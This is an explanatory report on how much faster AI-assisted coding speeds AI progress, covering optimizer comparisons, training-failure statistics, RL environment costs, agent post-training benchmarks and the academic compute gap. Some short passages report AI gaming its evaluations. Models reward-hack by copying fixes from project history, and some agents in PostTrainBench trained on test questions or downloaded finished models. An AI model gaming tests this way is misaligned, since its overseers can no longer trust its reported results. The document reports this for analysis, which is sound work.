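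Wen and colleagues blame many earlier claims of a 2x gain on badly tuned baselines. In one widely copied recipe, changing the learning rate alone made training with AdamW up to twice as fast. Keller Jordan, who runs the speedrun and helped create Muon, has a similar complaint about papers on new optimizers. "I only trust speedruns," he wrote, as quoted by the blogger varunneal. The speedrun gives many people a reason to tune the baseline, but it can't show whether a gain will shrink in larger models. Wen and colleagues found that the advantage of new optimizers shrinks with scale, unlike the transformer's advantage, which grows.

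Tuning might even explain why Muon's advantage shrinks as models grow. In *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that Muon kept an advantage of about 1.4x from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters when they correctly adjusted the learning rate and weight decay as the model grew. When they left both unchanged, the advantage quickly disappeared. Loss falls so slowly with compute that a 2% difference in loss can correspond to a 40% difference in compute, so a small tuning mistake can hide the whole gain.

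Three careful studies of models with 1.2 to 1.5 billion parameters measured Muon's gain at 1.1x, 1.4x and 1.9x. These models are about ten times the size of the one in the speedrun but far smaller than Kimi K2. Much of the disagreement is about tuning, so AI coders could help resolve it.

*SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) compared Muon with AdamW on larger models, with 30 billion and 72 billion parameters, using up to about 5 × 10^22 operations. Muon consistently matched or beat AdamW, and it kept improving when each training step used more text, while AdamW did not. This makes the prediction for 7 billion parameters look too pessimistic, although the larger models were mixture-of-experts designs and those in Wen and colleagues' study were not. The finding that Muon matched or beat AdamW also doesn't establish how large any gain is.

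Using Muon at this scale also takes engineering, because it needs whole matrices that labs normally split across many chips. *Dion3* (2026) attributes Moonshot's success partly to the training software of the time, which happened to divide the data in a way that suited Muon, and to Kimi K2's design, which kept most of its matrices small. Labs with other designs or newer software have more work to do, which AI coders could plausibly speed up.

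An idea that makes a final training run even 1.1x more efficient would save about $35 million on a run like GPT-4.5's, which cost about $390 million. That is 140 times the $250,000 of labor that METR estimates for the entire speedrun, though METR's figure leaves out the published research that contestants relied on. A lab could therefore afford to pay for many failed ideas to find another one as useful as Muon.

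A lab also needs compute to find out whether an improvement works at larger scale. To check Muon at the scale of Moonlight, Moonshot trained a second model with AdamW on 1.2 trillion tokens. That took about 1.6 × 10^22 operations, or roughly 11,000 hours on one H100 at 40% of its peak speed. A record speedrun uses nearly 60,000 times less chip time. The Muon model scored much higher on a coding test, 37.2 against 29.3, but the two were almost level on general knowledge, and the AdamW model did better on a test of reasoning. Faster coding would have made the comparison easier to set up, but Moonshot would still have needed the same chip time to run it.

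## The Llama 3 training run: compute lost to failures, and what engineering recovers

Every large training run wastes some of its chips' capacity, so better code can get more work out of the chips, though it can't replace the ones a large test needs. Meta measured some of that waste while training a 405-billion-parameter model on up to 16,384 H100 chips, and reported it in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024).

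Over 54 days, Meta counted 466 interruptions, an average of one every 2.8 hours. It had planned 47 of them, for maintenance or changes to settings or data, and the other 419 were unexpected.

| Cause | Unexpected interruptions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs, including their memory | 268 | 64% |
| Software bugs | 54 | 13% |
| Network switches and cables | 35 | 8% |
| Unplanned maintenance of host machines | 32 | 8% |
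| Everything else | 30 | 7% |

Meta's own figure for the GPU share of failures is 58.7%. It uses the paper's 30.1% for faulty GPUs, the largest category, but 148 out of 419 is 35%.

Even with a failure every few hours, Meta kept its effective training time, the share of elapsed time spent on training progress that wasn't lost, above 90%. It therefore lost at most a tenth of the 54 days, or about 130 hours, which averages to at most 17 minutes per interruption. Across all the chips, the lost time comes to at most 2.1 million chip-hours, or about $4 million at $2 per chip-hour.

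Without any failures, Meta would have got at most 1.11 times (1/0.9) as much training from the same chips in the same time.

### Why one broken chip stops the rest

The chips in a large run combine their results at every training step, so one failed chip can stop the other 16,383. Labs therefore regularly save checkpoints, which are copies of the model and everything else the run needs to continue. After a failure, the lab has to find the faulty machine, replace it, load the last checkpoint and repeat the steps since then. More frequent checkpoints leave fewer steps to repeat. *SCOUT* (2026) points out that once a lab can save and load checkpoints quickly, finding the faulty machine becomes the slow part.

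A straggler is a chip or machine that still works, but slowly. All the others have to wait for it, and it can be hard to find because nothing has crashed. Effective training time doesn't capture this loss, since it includes time when training is running slowly. According to *TrainMover* (2024), competing programs and network problems can slow training by 35% on average.

Training can go wrong even when the hardware is fine, for example through a loss spike, a sudden jump in the model's loss. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), a report on the Ling models, distinguishes narrow spikes, which last a few steps and do little harm, from wide ones, which can push a model's benchmark scores close to random guessing. Ling's developers skipped the affected update and fed the data back in later. Other labs roll the run back to a checkpoint from before the spike, which discards the training since then.

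Llama 3 had few loss spikes. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes an even more stable run, on 2,048 chips with no rollbacks. But *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports notable instability in the company's next generation, with spikes that came back after simple rollbacks. DeepSeek had to develop new techniques, including an automatic short rollback that temporarily changes how the model assigns tokens to its parts.

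### From a logbook to automatic recovery

Two years before Llama 3, Meta trained OPT-175B on 992 chips. Over about two months, hardware failures led to at least 35 manual restarts, in which engineers paused the run, tested the machines and removed the bad ones. Meta estimates in *OPT* (2022) that the run also had more than 70 automatic restarts. The engineers' published logbook documents over 40 interruptions within two weeks, according to the survey *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024).

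Engineers handled about a third of OPT's restarts by hand. In the Llama 3 run, only three of the 466 interruptions needed significant manual work. Llama 3's chips also failed less often. At OPT's failure rate per chip, the run would have had more than 1,500 interruptions.

Google made a similar improvement by keeping spare copies of the model in the machines' memory, so that a run could recover without reading a checkpoint from storage. *Gemini* (2023) reports that this raised the share of time its largest run spent on useful training from 85% to 97%, equivalent to 1.14x the compute.

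*Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the recovery system used by ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. When the system can't quickly tell which machine is at fault, it removes a whole group of machines, even though usually only one or two are broken. Spare machines are already running and can take over. The system can also save a checkpoint at every step, which slows training by less than 1%.

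| Run | Chips | Effective training time |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.0, largest run (2023) | number not published | 97% |
| Llama 3 405B (2024) | 16,384 | over 90% |
| ByteDance, two runs (2025) | 9,600 | up to 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 (2025) | several groups of 8,960 | about 89% |
| Beam (2026) | 6,144 | 77% |

The labs don't all count the same things. The 89% for Gemini 2.5 combines two figures from *Gemini 2.5* (2025). The chips were computing 93.4% of the time, but about 4.5% of the steps were repeats or rollbacks, mostly to debug the model. Still, the labs' figures show no steady improvement since 2023.

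One reason is that larger clusters fail more often. Suppose Meta had used ten times as many chips, each as reliable as before, and every interruption still wasted 17 minutes. The run would have had only 15 minutes of useful training between interruptions, and its effective training time would have fallen to 47%. During the Gemini 2.5 run, Google's chips failed several times an hour. Google's engineers had written software that let the run continue without the failed group of chips, which cut the loss from at least ten minutes per failure to tens of seconds. Labs need this kind of engineering just to keep effective training time near 90% as clusters grow.

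A less experienced lab can lose a lot of compute to failures. The training run for Beam, the first open model from the startup Reflection AI, restarted 103 times in 22 days, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Training typically resumed within ten minutes but took another half hour or more to get back to nearly full speed, so the run lost roughly an hour per restart.

Before the last fifth of the run, Reflection made several fixes, including better detection of faulty hardware and a different checkpoint schedule. Effective training time rose from 73.2% to 92.3%, a 1.26x gain. That probably overstates their effect, because the cluster had spent 1.7 days on other work. If all of that work came before the fixes, the true starting point was about 81% and the gain was 1.14x.

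Some of these fixes are ordinary programming. The run once crashed because its login credentials had expired. Engineers wrote a fix, but it missed the deadline for the software release, so they had to add it during the run. Faster coding could plausibly have finished the fix in time, but it would have done little about most of the other failures, since Reflection found that their frequency depended more on the cluster than on its own software.

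### Getting more out of working chips

Even when nothing is broken, chips run far below their peak speed, partly because they wait for data from memory and from one another. Utilization is the share of a chip's peak speed that goes into the model's own calculations. Llama 3's utilization was 43% on 8,192 chips, 41% on 16,384, and 38% during training on long texts. At 41% utilization and 90% effective training time, Meta got about 37% of the computation its chips could theoretically do.

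Utilization leaves much more room for improvement than the 1.11x from perfect reliability. Nobody gets close to 100% utilization, but raising it from 41% to 50% would provide 1.22x as much useful compute.

Reflection's engineers found that one kernel (a small program that runs on the chip) was using so much of each chip that communication between the chips had to wait. They replaced it with an existing Nvidia kernel, which cut the time per training step by 10%. This allowed 1.11x as many steps per hour, the same gain Meta could have made by preventing every failure.

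ByteDance's gains were larger. It started two long runs with a simple version of its code and kept improving the code while the models trained. By the end, utilization was 1.25x its initial level in one run and 1.58x in the other, which trained a mixture-of-experts model.

If utilization rose steadily over each run, coding fast enough to have the final code on the first day would have given ByteDance 1.11x as much training in the first run and 1.22x in the second. AI coders seem well suited to this work, because engineers can measure a kernel's speed within minutes and see whether a change helped without training a model.

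But new code also causes failures. In one month of ByteDance's large jobs, engineers' own code caused 41 of the 62 crashes from illegal memory access. Wan and colleagues found that the mixture-of-experts run, which needed more custom code, lost more time to failures and restarts.

### Bugs that don't stop the run

Some faults produce wrong numbers without stopping the run. These may well waste more compute than crashes, which are at least easy to notice.

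Silent data corruption is a hardware fault in which a chip makes a calculation error without reporting it. The error spreads to other chips when they combine their results. Google expected this to affect its first Gemini runs every week or two. For Gemini 2.5, it automatically repeated any step that looked suspicious. These were about 0.25% of all steps, and 6% of the repeats revealed real hardware errors, or about one step in every 6,700. ByteDance once needed more than eight hours of testing to find the chips responsible for such errors, and Nvidia's diagnostic tool caught only 70% of these faults in ByteDance's clusters.

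Software bugs can be just as hard to find. OpenAI ran into one while training GPT-4.5. It had written most of its kernels itself but in rare cases used standard operations from PyTorch, a software library for AI. In a talk quoted in the online notes *GPT-4.5*, a member of the team described a crash that happened only once every hundred or thousand steps and was "very easy to dismiss", but the team kept investigating. Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5* identifies a problem with torch.sum, PyTorch's function for adding up numbers, and reports that bugs like this led to wrong results without any warning.

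A bug like this can spoil a final training run. Hugging Face lost a trillion tokens of training, equal to 9% of the full run, to the problem that forced it to restart SmolLM3. Meta lost about the same share to all 466 interruptions.

A silent bug can also mislead an experiment. Suppose a researcher tests a change that would make training 1.2x more efficient, but a bug cancels out the benefit. The lab drops the idea and, without knowing it, loses more than it would gain from perfect reliability. No lab has published how much it loses to silent bugs, and none could know the full amount, because some bugs are never found.

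AI coders could help by writing more checks. Reflection compares every new kernel with a slow but simple version of the same operation. Before it accepts a new kernel or moves to another cluster, it also trains a series of small models to make sure the loss hasn't changed. This takes a lot of engineering but little compute compared with a final run. While moving to new chips, Reflection found that a widely used attention kernel gave incorrect results with the model design it was using, so it changed the design.

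But AI coders produce far more code for people to check. If people miss bugs more often, some of the time saved on writing experiments will be lost to experiments that give wrong results.

### How much extra compute better code is worth

The useful compute in a run is

chips × time × effective training time × utilization

where both of the last two factors are shares between 0 and 1. Suppose a lab starts where Meta was with Llama 3 and raises effective training time from 90% to 97% and utilization from 41% to 50%. It gets 1.31x as much from the same chips. For a lab that triples its compute every year, that is worth about three months of growth.

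The extra compute doesn't count as algorithmic progress, but it can speed up algorithmic progress if experiments become more efficient too. With the illustrative exponent of 0.45 on experiment compute, 1.31x the compute makes algorithmic progress 1.13x faster. The exponent on labor may already include some of this speedup, since a lab's engineers also improve the training software, so it would be wrong to add all of it to the earlier estimates.

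Most of this gain is also one-off. The lab keeps its higher level of useful compute, but it can't raise effective training time from 90% to 97% again next year. At 97%, perfect reliability would increase useful compute by only another factor of 1.03. Algorithmic gains have no such limit, because each new method can build on the last.

New chips, larger clusters and new model designs bring back some of the waste. Beam ran on newer chips than Llama 3 and used a mixture-of-experts design, and its utilization was only 21% at full speed. One member of the GPT-4.5 team loosely recalled that, early in training, the estimated time to finish was about two years. The estimate fell as the team fixed problems. AI coders could shorten the time it takes to reduce this waste after each such change.

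Engineers can't always find problems before the run begins. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes a run on 504 chips in which a storage bottleneck appeared only when about 60 machines were working together. Tests on two to four machines hadn't revealed it. Engineers can fix such a problem quickly once they find it, but they need the full cluster to find it.

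## Building reinforcement-learning environments: where labor may matter most

Faster coding probably helps post-training more than any other part of model development. Post-training starts from an existing model, so a lab can make progress without paying for another large pretraining run (the initial training on text). Much of the work is writing software, such as tasks for the model to practice on, programs that grade its answers, pipelines that prepare data, and evaluations that show whether the model has improved. Researchers can also run many experiments quickly, often fine-tuning and scoring a small model within hours.

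Forecasters in a 2025 pilot study also thought post-training was the component of AI progress most likely to accelerate rapidly, and that physical compute was unlikely to. METR and the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed eight people with experience in AI research or in forecasting AI, and ten "superforecasters", who have excellent records at predicting world events. Both groups held these views. They were also asked how likely it was that, before 2029, effective compute would grow as much in two years as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median answer was 20% among the experts and 8% among the superforecasters.

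The forecasts are weak evidence about coding. The sample was tiny, and participants' answers to some questions differed by several orders of magnitude. Post-training could also accelerate because labs give it more compute.

### What an environment contains

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a model by trial and error. The model attempts a task, a program scores the attempt, and training makes successful strategies more likely. An RL environment consists of a task, an automatic grader, and whatever the model needs to work on the task, such as a folder of code or a copy of a website.

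In January 2026, Epoch AI's newsletter published interviews by Barber and Denain with 18 people at environment startups, young AI labs and frontier labs. One environment described in the interviews is a copy of Airbnb where the model must find the cheapest two-bedroom listing for certain dates. Another is a spreadsheet program where it must build a table of revenue by region, which the grader compares with a correct one. Labs began with math and coding, but environments for office work, such as filing expense reports, are growing quickly.

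Specialized startups build many of the environments. Older data companies such as Mercor and Surge sell them too, and can staff a large project faster than a lab can hire. Labs also build their own, partly to keep their training priorities secret.

A copy of a website costs about $20,000, and a faithful copy of a complicated product like Slack can cost $300,000, though hundreds of tasks can share one copy. Most tasks cost $200 to $2,000 each, but a few complex software tasks cost $20,000. A lab that wants to be the only buyer pays four to five times as much.

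### One coding task, from idea to training signal

To teach a model to fix bugs, a builder can find a software project in which someone has already fixed one, restore the code to the version just before the fix, and package it with the tools a programmer would use. The prompt describes the bug. The grader runs tests that fail now and should pass after the model's fix, along with tests that pass now and should still pass.

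Next, the builder looks for ways the model could cheat. For example, if the package includes the project's later history, the model can look up the fix and copy it. This kind of cheating is known as reward hacking. Interviewees called resistance to it the most important sign of quality, and one founder said that achieving this resistance takes many rounds of checking.

The builder also has to set the right difficulty. Several interviewees wanted the model to succeed in at least 2–3% of attempts, or at least once in 64 or 128. A task the model never solves may be impossible, unless a person has solved it without seeing the answer.

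Common training methods compare attempts at the same task. If two of 64 attempts pass, the average score is 0.03. In the simplest version, training reinforces each successful attempt with a weight of 0.97 and discourages each failed one with a weight of 0.03. If all 64 attempts fail, or all pass, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing. Hard tasks therefore use a lot of compute. With 16 attempts, a task the model solves 30% of the time almost always produces both passes and failures, but a task it solves 2% of the time produces both only 28% of the time.

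A flawed grader makes training reinforce the wrong behavior. Suppose two attempts fix a bug themselves and six copy the fix from the project's history. The grader gives all eight the same score, so three quarters of the reinforcement goes to copying. Later attempts will copy more often, so copying will receive an even larger share.

Even an honest pass can teach bad habits, because tests show whether code works but say little about whether it is well designed.

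AI coders can do much of the packaging and test-writing, and they can look for ways a model could cheat. Labs will keep needing this work, because a task stops being useful once the model has mastered it. One interviewee suggested dropping a task when the pass rate reaches about 70%.

### What limits the supply of good tasks

Interviewees said the hardest part was making more environments without lowering quality. Finding experts was easier than managing them and checking their work, including whether they had used a language model to do it. One founder said only this difficulty kept the company from earning more.

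Faster coding can make the problem worse by producing more bad environments. A lab researcher complained that people "vibe code a buggy website which isn't useful", meaning they let AI write the code without checking it carefully. Many of the interviewees sell environments and have an interest in describing good ones as scarce, but this researcher was complaining that there were too many bad ones.

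AI can also help with the checking. In *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo*, Gao, Yu and colleagues (2026) used an automatic pipeline to build 281 environments. In each one, an agent has to train a small model to do better on some test. AI agents screened research papers and an existing collection of tests, found 547 candidates, located the data and got the grading code to run. The pipeline then removed tests with unstable scores and tests on which a stronger model did no better than a weak one.

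The pipeline reused tests that researchers had already designed, so the agents mostly saved engineering time. Someone still had to decide what was worth testing and what counted as a good answer.

### What a task costs to train on

Barber and Denain report that Mechanize, a startup that builds environments, estimates that labs spend about $2,400 on compute per task during training. That is more than most tasks cost to make. According to The Information, Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in a year. At $200 to $2,000 per task, $1 billion would buy between 500,000 and 5 million tasks, and training on all of them would cost $1.2 billion to $12 billion in compute. Anthropic spent about $6 billion on all its R&D compute in the first half of 2026.

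High compute costs give labs a reason to spend more on task quality. Suppose a lab spends $2,400 on compute for each task it trains on, and discovers which tasks are flawed only after training. Including compute, each sound task costs $4,833 if the lab buys $500 tasks, of which 60% are sound, and $4,105 if it buys $1,500 tasks, of which 95% are sound.

Suppose half the cost of a $1,500 task is coding, and AI makes the coding five times faster. The task then costs $900, and a sound one costs $3,474 including compute. The lab gets 1.18x as many sound tasks for its money, about the same as the 1.19x speedup in algorithmic progress implied by a labor exponent of one third. Even if making tasks cost nothing, the lab would get only 1.63x as many.

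Faster coding helps a lab more when it has enough chips but too few good tasks. The same 1.67x labor uplift could then produce up to 1.67x as many tasks, if checking them doesn't hold up the work. The founder who couldn't make enough tasks to meet demand is some evidence that labs were in this position in January 2026.

Whether they still are depends on how much compute RL uses. Kourabi and Patel (2026) of SemiAnalysis wrote that month that major capability gains were coming from increases in RL compute, and that labs intended to scale it further. If so, some of the recent progress in post-training came from added compute and would have happened without faster coding. As labs train on more tasks, with more attempts at each, compute could again become the main limit.

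### Agents that post-train models themselves

Several experiments in 2026 tested whether AI agents could do post-training on their own. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave each agent 28 assignments, one for each pairing of four small base models with seven tests. In each assignment, the agent had ten hours on one H100 chip, with internet access, to raise the score of a model that had only been pretrained. It had to find data, choose a method and write all the training code. It wasn't allowed to train on the test questions or substitute another model.

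In *PostTrainBench*, the best agent in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6, raised the models' average score from 7.5 to 23.2, while the developers' own post-trained versions scored 51.1. Much of the agent's improvement could be matched without post-training, since the original models scored 18.1 when their prompts included a few worked examples. The conference version of the paper gives 27.9 for the best agent.

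By November, *TrainExplorer* (2026) reported 36.2 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 39.0 for its own system, which coordinates several agents.

| Test | Base models | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.6 Sol | TrainExplorer | Developers' versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using software tools | 1.5 | 75.9 | 94.4 | 92.0 | 85.0 |
| School math | 20.4 | 41.0 | 69.5 | 78.5 | 87.0 |
| Coding | 12.8 | 24.7 | 64.0 | 59.0 | 71.5 |
| Graduate-level science | 8.5 | 25.5 | 30.1 | 31.8 | 36.2 |
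| Health advice | 9.5 | 18.8 | 27.4 | 30.9 | 43.3 |
| Creative writing | 1.3 | 7.8 | 26.4 | 34.7 | 70.2 |
| Competition math | 1.7 | 5.0 | 7.5 | 11.4 | 29.2 |
| Weighted average | 7.5 | 23.2 | 36.2 | 39.0 | 51.1 |

The best system closed 36% of the gap between the base models and their developers' versions in March, and 72% in November. A July change to the benchmark made cheating harder, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable. In the March tests, some agents trained on the test questions or downloaded a finished model instead of training one.

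Agents do best on tasks where a program can easily check the answer, such as tool use, and do much worse at creative writing and competition math. Developers have a harder task, because each of their versions has to be good at everything, whereas an agent trains a separate model for each test. But developers also use thousands of chip-hours for post-training, compared with the agents' ten.

Coding speed doesn't seem to separate good agents from bad ones. TrainExplorer uses the open model GLM-5.2, which scores 31.7 with ordinary coding software. TrainExplorer adds a library of over 300 papers to choose methods from, and changes one part of the training at a time to isolate what helped. These two additions raised the score by 7.3 points with the same model.

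Gao and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 scored 27.8 after making 522 training attempts across the 28 assignments, and 21% of those attempts improved its results. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored higher, at 36.4, with only 202 attempts, 49% of which improved its results. Part of its lead may come from using larger models to teach the small ones, which it did in ten attempts and GPT-5.5 did in none.

In one of Rank and colleagues' examples, Claude Opus 4.5 had ten hours to train a model but began with a run on 203,000 coding examples that would have taken almost 15. It lost nearly six hours before the run timed out, then switched to much smaller datasets and raised the model's coding score from 0% to 37%. The whole attempt cost $4.62 for Claude and about $25 for chip time, so better planning would have saved far more than faster coding.

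Gao and colleagues used their 281 environments to teach planning of this kind. They recorded stronger models working on the tasks, kept 324 good sessions, and trained a 35-billion-parameter model to imitate them. Its score on PostTrainBench rose from 13.1 to 30.0. The way they selected sessions made a large difference. On a shorter version of the benchmark, the model scored 53.3 when they kept only sessions that both avoided known mistakes and improved the small model, 30.7 when they checked only for mistakes, and 26.1 when they checked only for improvement.

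### Half-hour tests and a comparison with researchers

The most favorable evidence for cheap labor comes from safety training. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents reduce ten kinds of bad behavior, including deception and flattery, in small models. For each behavior, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours and shared their results. They tested each method with about 30 minutes of training on one H200 chip.

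For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to propose a method. Their ideas covered seven of the ten behaviors, and the agents' best method beat the researchers' best on all seven. The agents took an average of 6.4 hours to overtake the researchers. At about $4 an hour each, five agents cost $128 over that time, not counting chips, while eight hours of one researcher's time cost $1,200.

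The experiment doesn't show that the agents had better ideas than the researchers. The researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a result, and the agents' best score was the highest of about 150, so luck alone would raise it. But when a test takes half an hour on one chip, cheap labor can run enough tests to find something good. Starting the agents from a researcher's idea didn't improve their results.

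Tests took just as little compute in the NanoGPT speedrun, where agents achieved little. A likely reason is that contestants had already spent well over a year improving the speedrun, while nobody had tuned these small models for these behaviors.

Chen and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for a frontier model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours on the task and tested more than 50 solutions. The best solution used only about 2,400 examples, and the model trained on them scored 65% on an automated safety audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. The early version had already received some safety training, and Sonnet 5 was optimizing for the same audit that produced the score. The work made the model better behaved rather than more capable, so it doesn't count as algorithmic progress. However, improving capabilities takes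 much the same kind of engineering.

Short tests may become less useful as models take on longer work. Chen and colleagues note that harder problems may appear only when a model works for days, and that researchers may need many such runs to measure them. Barber and Denain's interviewees also expected environments to move toward long tasks.

### When experts are the limit

A shortage of good data could limit progress even at a lab with plenty of engineers and chips. Peter McIntyre runs Trajectory Labs, which builds environments that train models to resist hidden malicious instructions. In Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, he said the work depends on a few people who are very good at attacking AI systems. If a company tries to expand too fast, he said, "you'll just produce slop." He has a commercial interest in saying so, but the interviews with other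 builders support him.

Tom Davidson of Forethought expects the shortage to be temporary. AI can already produce its own practice material in math and coding, because checking an answer is easier than finding one. He also thinks AI researchers could discover learning methods that need far less data, since people can learn from very little; a teenager, for example, learns to drive in about 20 hours.

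Tom Reed, a former researcher at the AI governance organization GovAI, replies that much of the necessary data doesn't exist. Skills such as choosing experiments or running a huge cluster are mostly in people's heads. He thinks that even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and explained their work, collecting enough data would take months and the first attempt to train on it would fail.

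Davidson's argument relies on a better learning method that labs don't yet have, so it is weak evidence that today's coding tools can overcome the shortage. Reed's argument is stronger for factories than for AI research, where much of the work leaves a record in code and test results. Labs also employ many of the experts they need to build environments about AI research, but those experts must take time from their own research to write and check the tasks.

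## Universities short of compute, and Meta short of researchers

Universities and Meta are close to natural experiments, because circumstances rather than an experimenter determined how much labor and compute they had. Universities have many able AI researchers but little compute, so they give some idea of what researchers can do without much compute. Meta had an enormous amount of compute in 2025 but no leading model, and it spent heavily to hire the researchers it lacked.

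### Universities' share of the largest models

Universities once built most large models. In *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning*, Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues (2024) studied 650 notable models and classed a model as large if its training compute was in the top quarter for its time. Academic labs built about 65% of the large models in the early 2010s and about 10% in the early 2020s. Only one of the 23 models with more than a billion parameters released in 2022 came from academia alone.

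A 2023 paper in *Science* by Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson found an even more lopsided split among the largest models. Companies built 96% of them, according to Eastwood's *Study: Industry now dominates AI research*.

Academia's share of notable AI models is now small. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 95 notable models released in 2025. Companies built 87 of them without academic partners, while academia built one on its own and five jointly with companies.

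These counts exaggerate the decline of academic research, because a model often qualifies as notable by beating earlier ones, which tends to take a lot of compute. Academics still wrote 68% of AI publications in 2024. Stanford HAI also reports that the number of company papers among the year's 100 most cited fell from 19 in 2022 to 6 in 2024, though labs may be publishing less of their best work.

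### Research on four chips

In April 2024, *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 50 academics at 35 institutions about their hardware. The typical researcher could use four GPUs for a few days per experiment. Eighty-five percent had no budget for renting cloud computers, and 41% said their institution's cluster couldn't combine several machines for one job. One respondent said getting access to a chip could take two or three days.

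Published research shows the same pattern. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined papers about large general-purpose models at eight leading conferences. The median accepted paper used four GPUs. The true figure is probably higher, because most papers didn't give a number and 46% of the researchers whose papers Hao and colleagues could check said they had used more than the paper showed.

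The table shows how long some past experiments would take on four A100s, an older Nvidia chip common at universities, running at 40% of peak speed.

| Work | Operations | Time on four A100s |
|---|---|---|
| All experiments in the original transformer paper | 4 × 10^19 | 22 hours |
| The AdamW run that Moonshot used to check Muon | 1.6 × 10^22 | 1 year |
| The Chinchilla experiments | 10^23 | 6 years |

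Better code speeds up training on these chips. With default settings, training Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion parameters, would take 41 days on four A100s. Khandelwal and colleagues cut this to 18 days by combining existing techniques, such as faster kernels and ways to save memory. Their average speedup across the Pythia models was 4.3x. To find the best combinations, they tested nearly 3,000 configurations, which took about 2,000 GPU-hours. AI coders could do this kind of search for any academic group.

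Frontier labs would gain much less, because they have presumably made most of these fixes already. And 4.3x is small compared with the gap in hardware. Harvard, UT Austin and Princeton announced purchases of a combined 1,284 H100s in 2023 and 2024, according to Stanford HAI. Meta announced it would buy 350,000, or 273 times as many.

### Universities are short of people too

It would be easy to conclude that labor achieves little without compute. But many academics say they lack people more than chips.

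*Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2022 survey of more than 500 AI researchers in the United States, about two thirds of them academics. Asked what they would do first if their project's budget doubled, 52% said they would hire researchers or engineers, and about a fifth said they would buy compute. Respondents had also abandoned projects for lack of people or data more often than for lack of compute.

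This survey is weak evidence about frontier models. It took place before ChatGPT came out, and it included many people in fields such as robotics and computer vision. The researchers who already used the most compute were the most worried about not having enough. Still, it shows that universities aren't a clear example of plentiful labor and scarce compute.

Companies hire many of the best AI researchers away from universities. Eastwood reports that about 70% of people with a PhD in AI now go to work in industry, up from 20% two decades ago. *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers* finds that young, highly cited scholars at leading institutions are the most likely to leave. Their published research tends to become less novel and less influential after the move, even though they probably have more compute. That could be because companies keep the most valuable results secret.

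Universities also lack engineers. Besiroglu and colleagues point out that academic groups rarely have the dedicated staff needed to run a large cluster, because PhD students mostly work alone or in small teams. AI coders could do some of this work. But academics also had access to coding tools in 2025, and they built only one of that year's 95 notable models on their own. This suggests that faster coding isn't enough to bring universities back to the frontier, although the tools have improved a lot since then.

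### Ideas that labs took from universities

Counting models also gives academics no credit for methods that companies adopt. Two important ones came largely from Stanford.

FlashAttention is a kernel that gives the same result as ordinary attention but moves much less data in and out of the chip's main memory, which makes it faster. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model directly on pairs of better and worse answers. It is simpler than the usual method, which first trains a separate model to predict which answers people prefer, then uses its scores for reinforcement learning. Meta used DPO to post-train Llama 3.

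These examples suggest that labor can achieve a lot with little compute. FlashAttention is a programming achievement, and kernels take little compute to test. Barnett's catalog of innovations also includes several that took almost no compute to develop. But people remember FlashAttention and DPO because they worked. Nobody has counted the academic methods that looked good on a few chips and failed in larger models, so it's hard to say how often a lab can trust an academic method without running its own tests.

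### Labs with a tenth of the compute

Smaller AI companies make a better comparison than universities, because they have engineers and want to build leading models. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese labs MiniMax and Z.ai combined. In *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Epoch AI concludes that labs like these probably can't make up for such a gap.

Labs short of compute could try to innovate faster. They have a strong reason to look for methods that save compute, and a risky idea that fails in a small training run wastes less compute than one that fails in a large run. DeepSeek has found several such methods, including a form of attention that needs less memory. But richer labs can test more ideas and pay more for talent. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for the cost of living.

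Epoch AI also notes that OpenAI and Google developed the transformer, scaling laws and reasoning models. It concedes that having a lot of compute doesn't mean they needed it for these discoveries. The transformer experiments support this objection, since they would take less than a day on four A100s.

Copying is easier than inventing. After OpenAI released its first reasoning model, several labs built their own within months. A small academic team came fairly close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months, working from only a rough description of the system. The team's version scored 80 on an accuracy measure where AlphaFold 2 scored 90. But a lab that copies a method still has to train its own model, which may take another three months, and richer labs can copy from poorer ones just as well.

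A lab can also train its model on the outputs of a better one, which is loosely called distillation. DeepSeek transferred much of its R1 model's reasoning ability to smaller models using about 4 billion tokens of text, a tiny amount compared with pretraining. Epoch AI guesses that distillation makes training several times more efficient. Distillation is the most promising of these approaches for catching up, but a lab that relies on someone else's better model will struggle to overtake that model.

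The Cobb–Douglas formula gives a rough estimate of the labor needed to offset a shortage of compute. With the illustrative exponents of 0.55 on labor and 0.45 on compute, a lab with a tenth of its rival's experiment compute needs 6.6 times as much labor to make algorithmic progress at the same pace. With exponents of one third on labor and two thirds on compute, it needs 100 times as much. If the smaller lab had AI coders and its rival didn't, a labor uplift of 1.67x would offset a compute gap of 1.9x with the first set of exponents and 1.3x with the second.

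In practice both labs have AI coders, and the richer one can afford to run more of them. Epoch AI thinks this could widen the gap in capabilities even if the gap in compute stays the same.

### Meta's hiring in 2025

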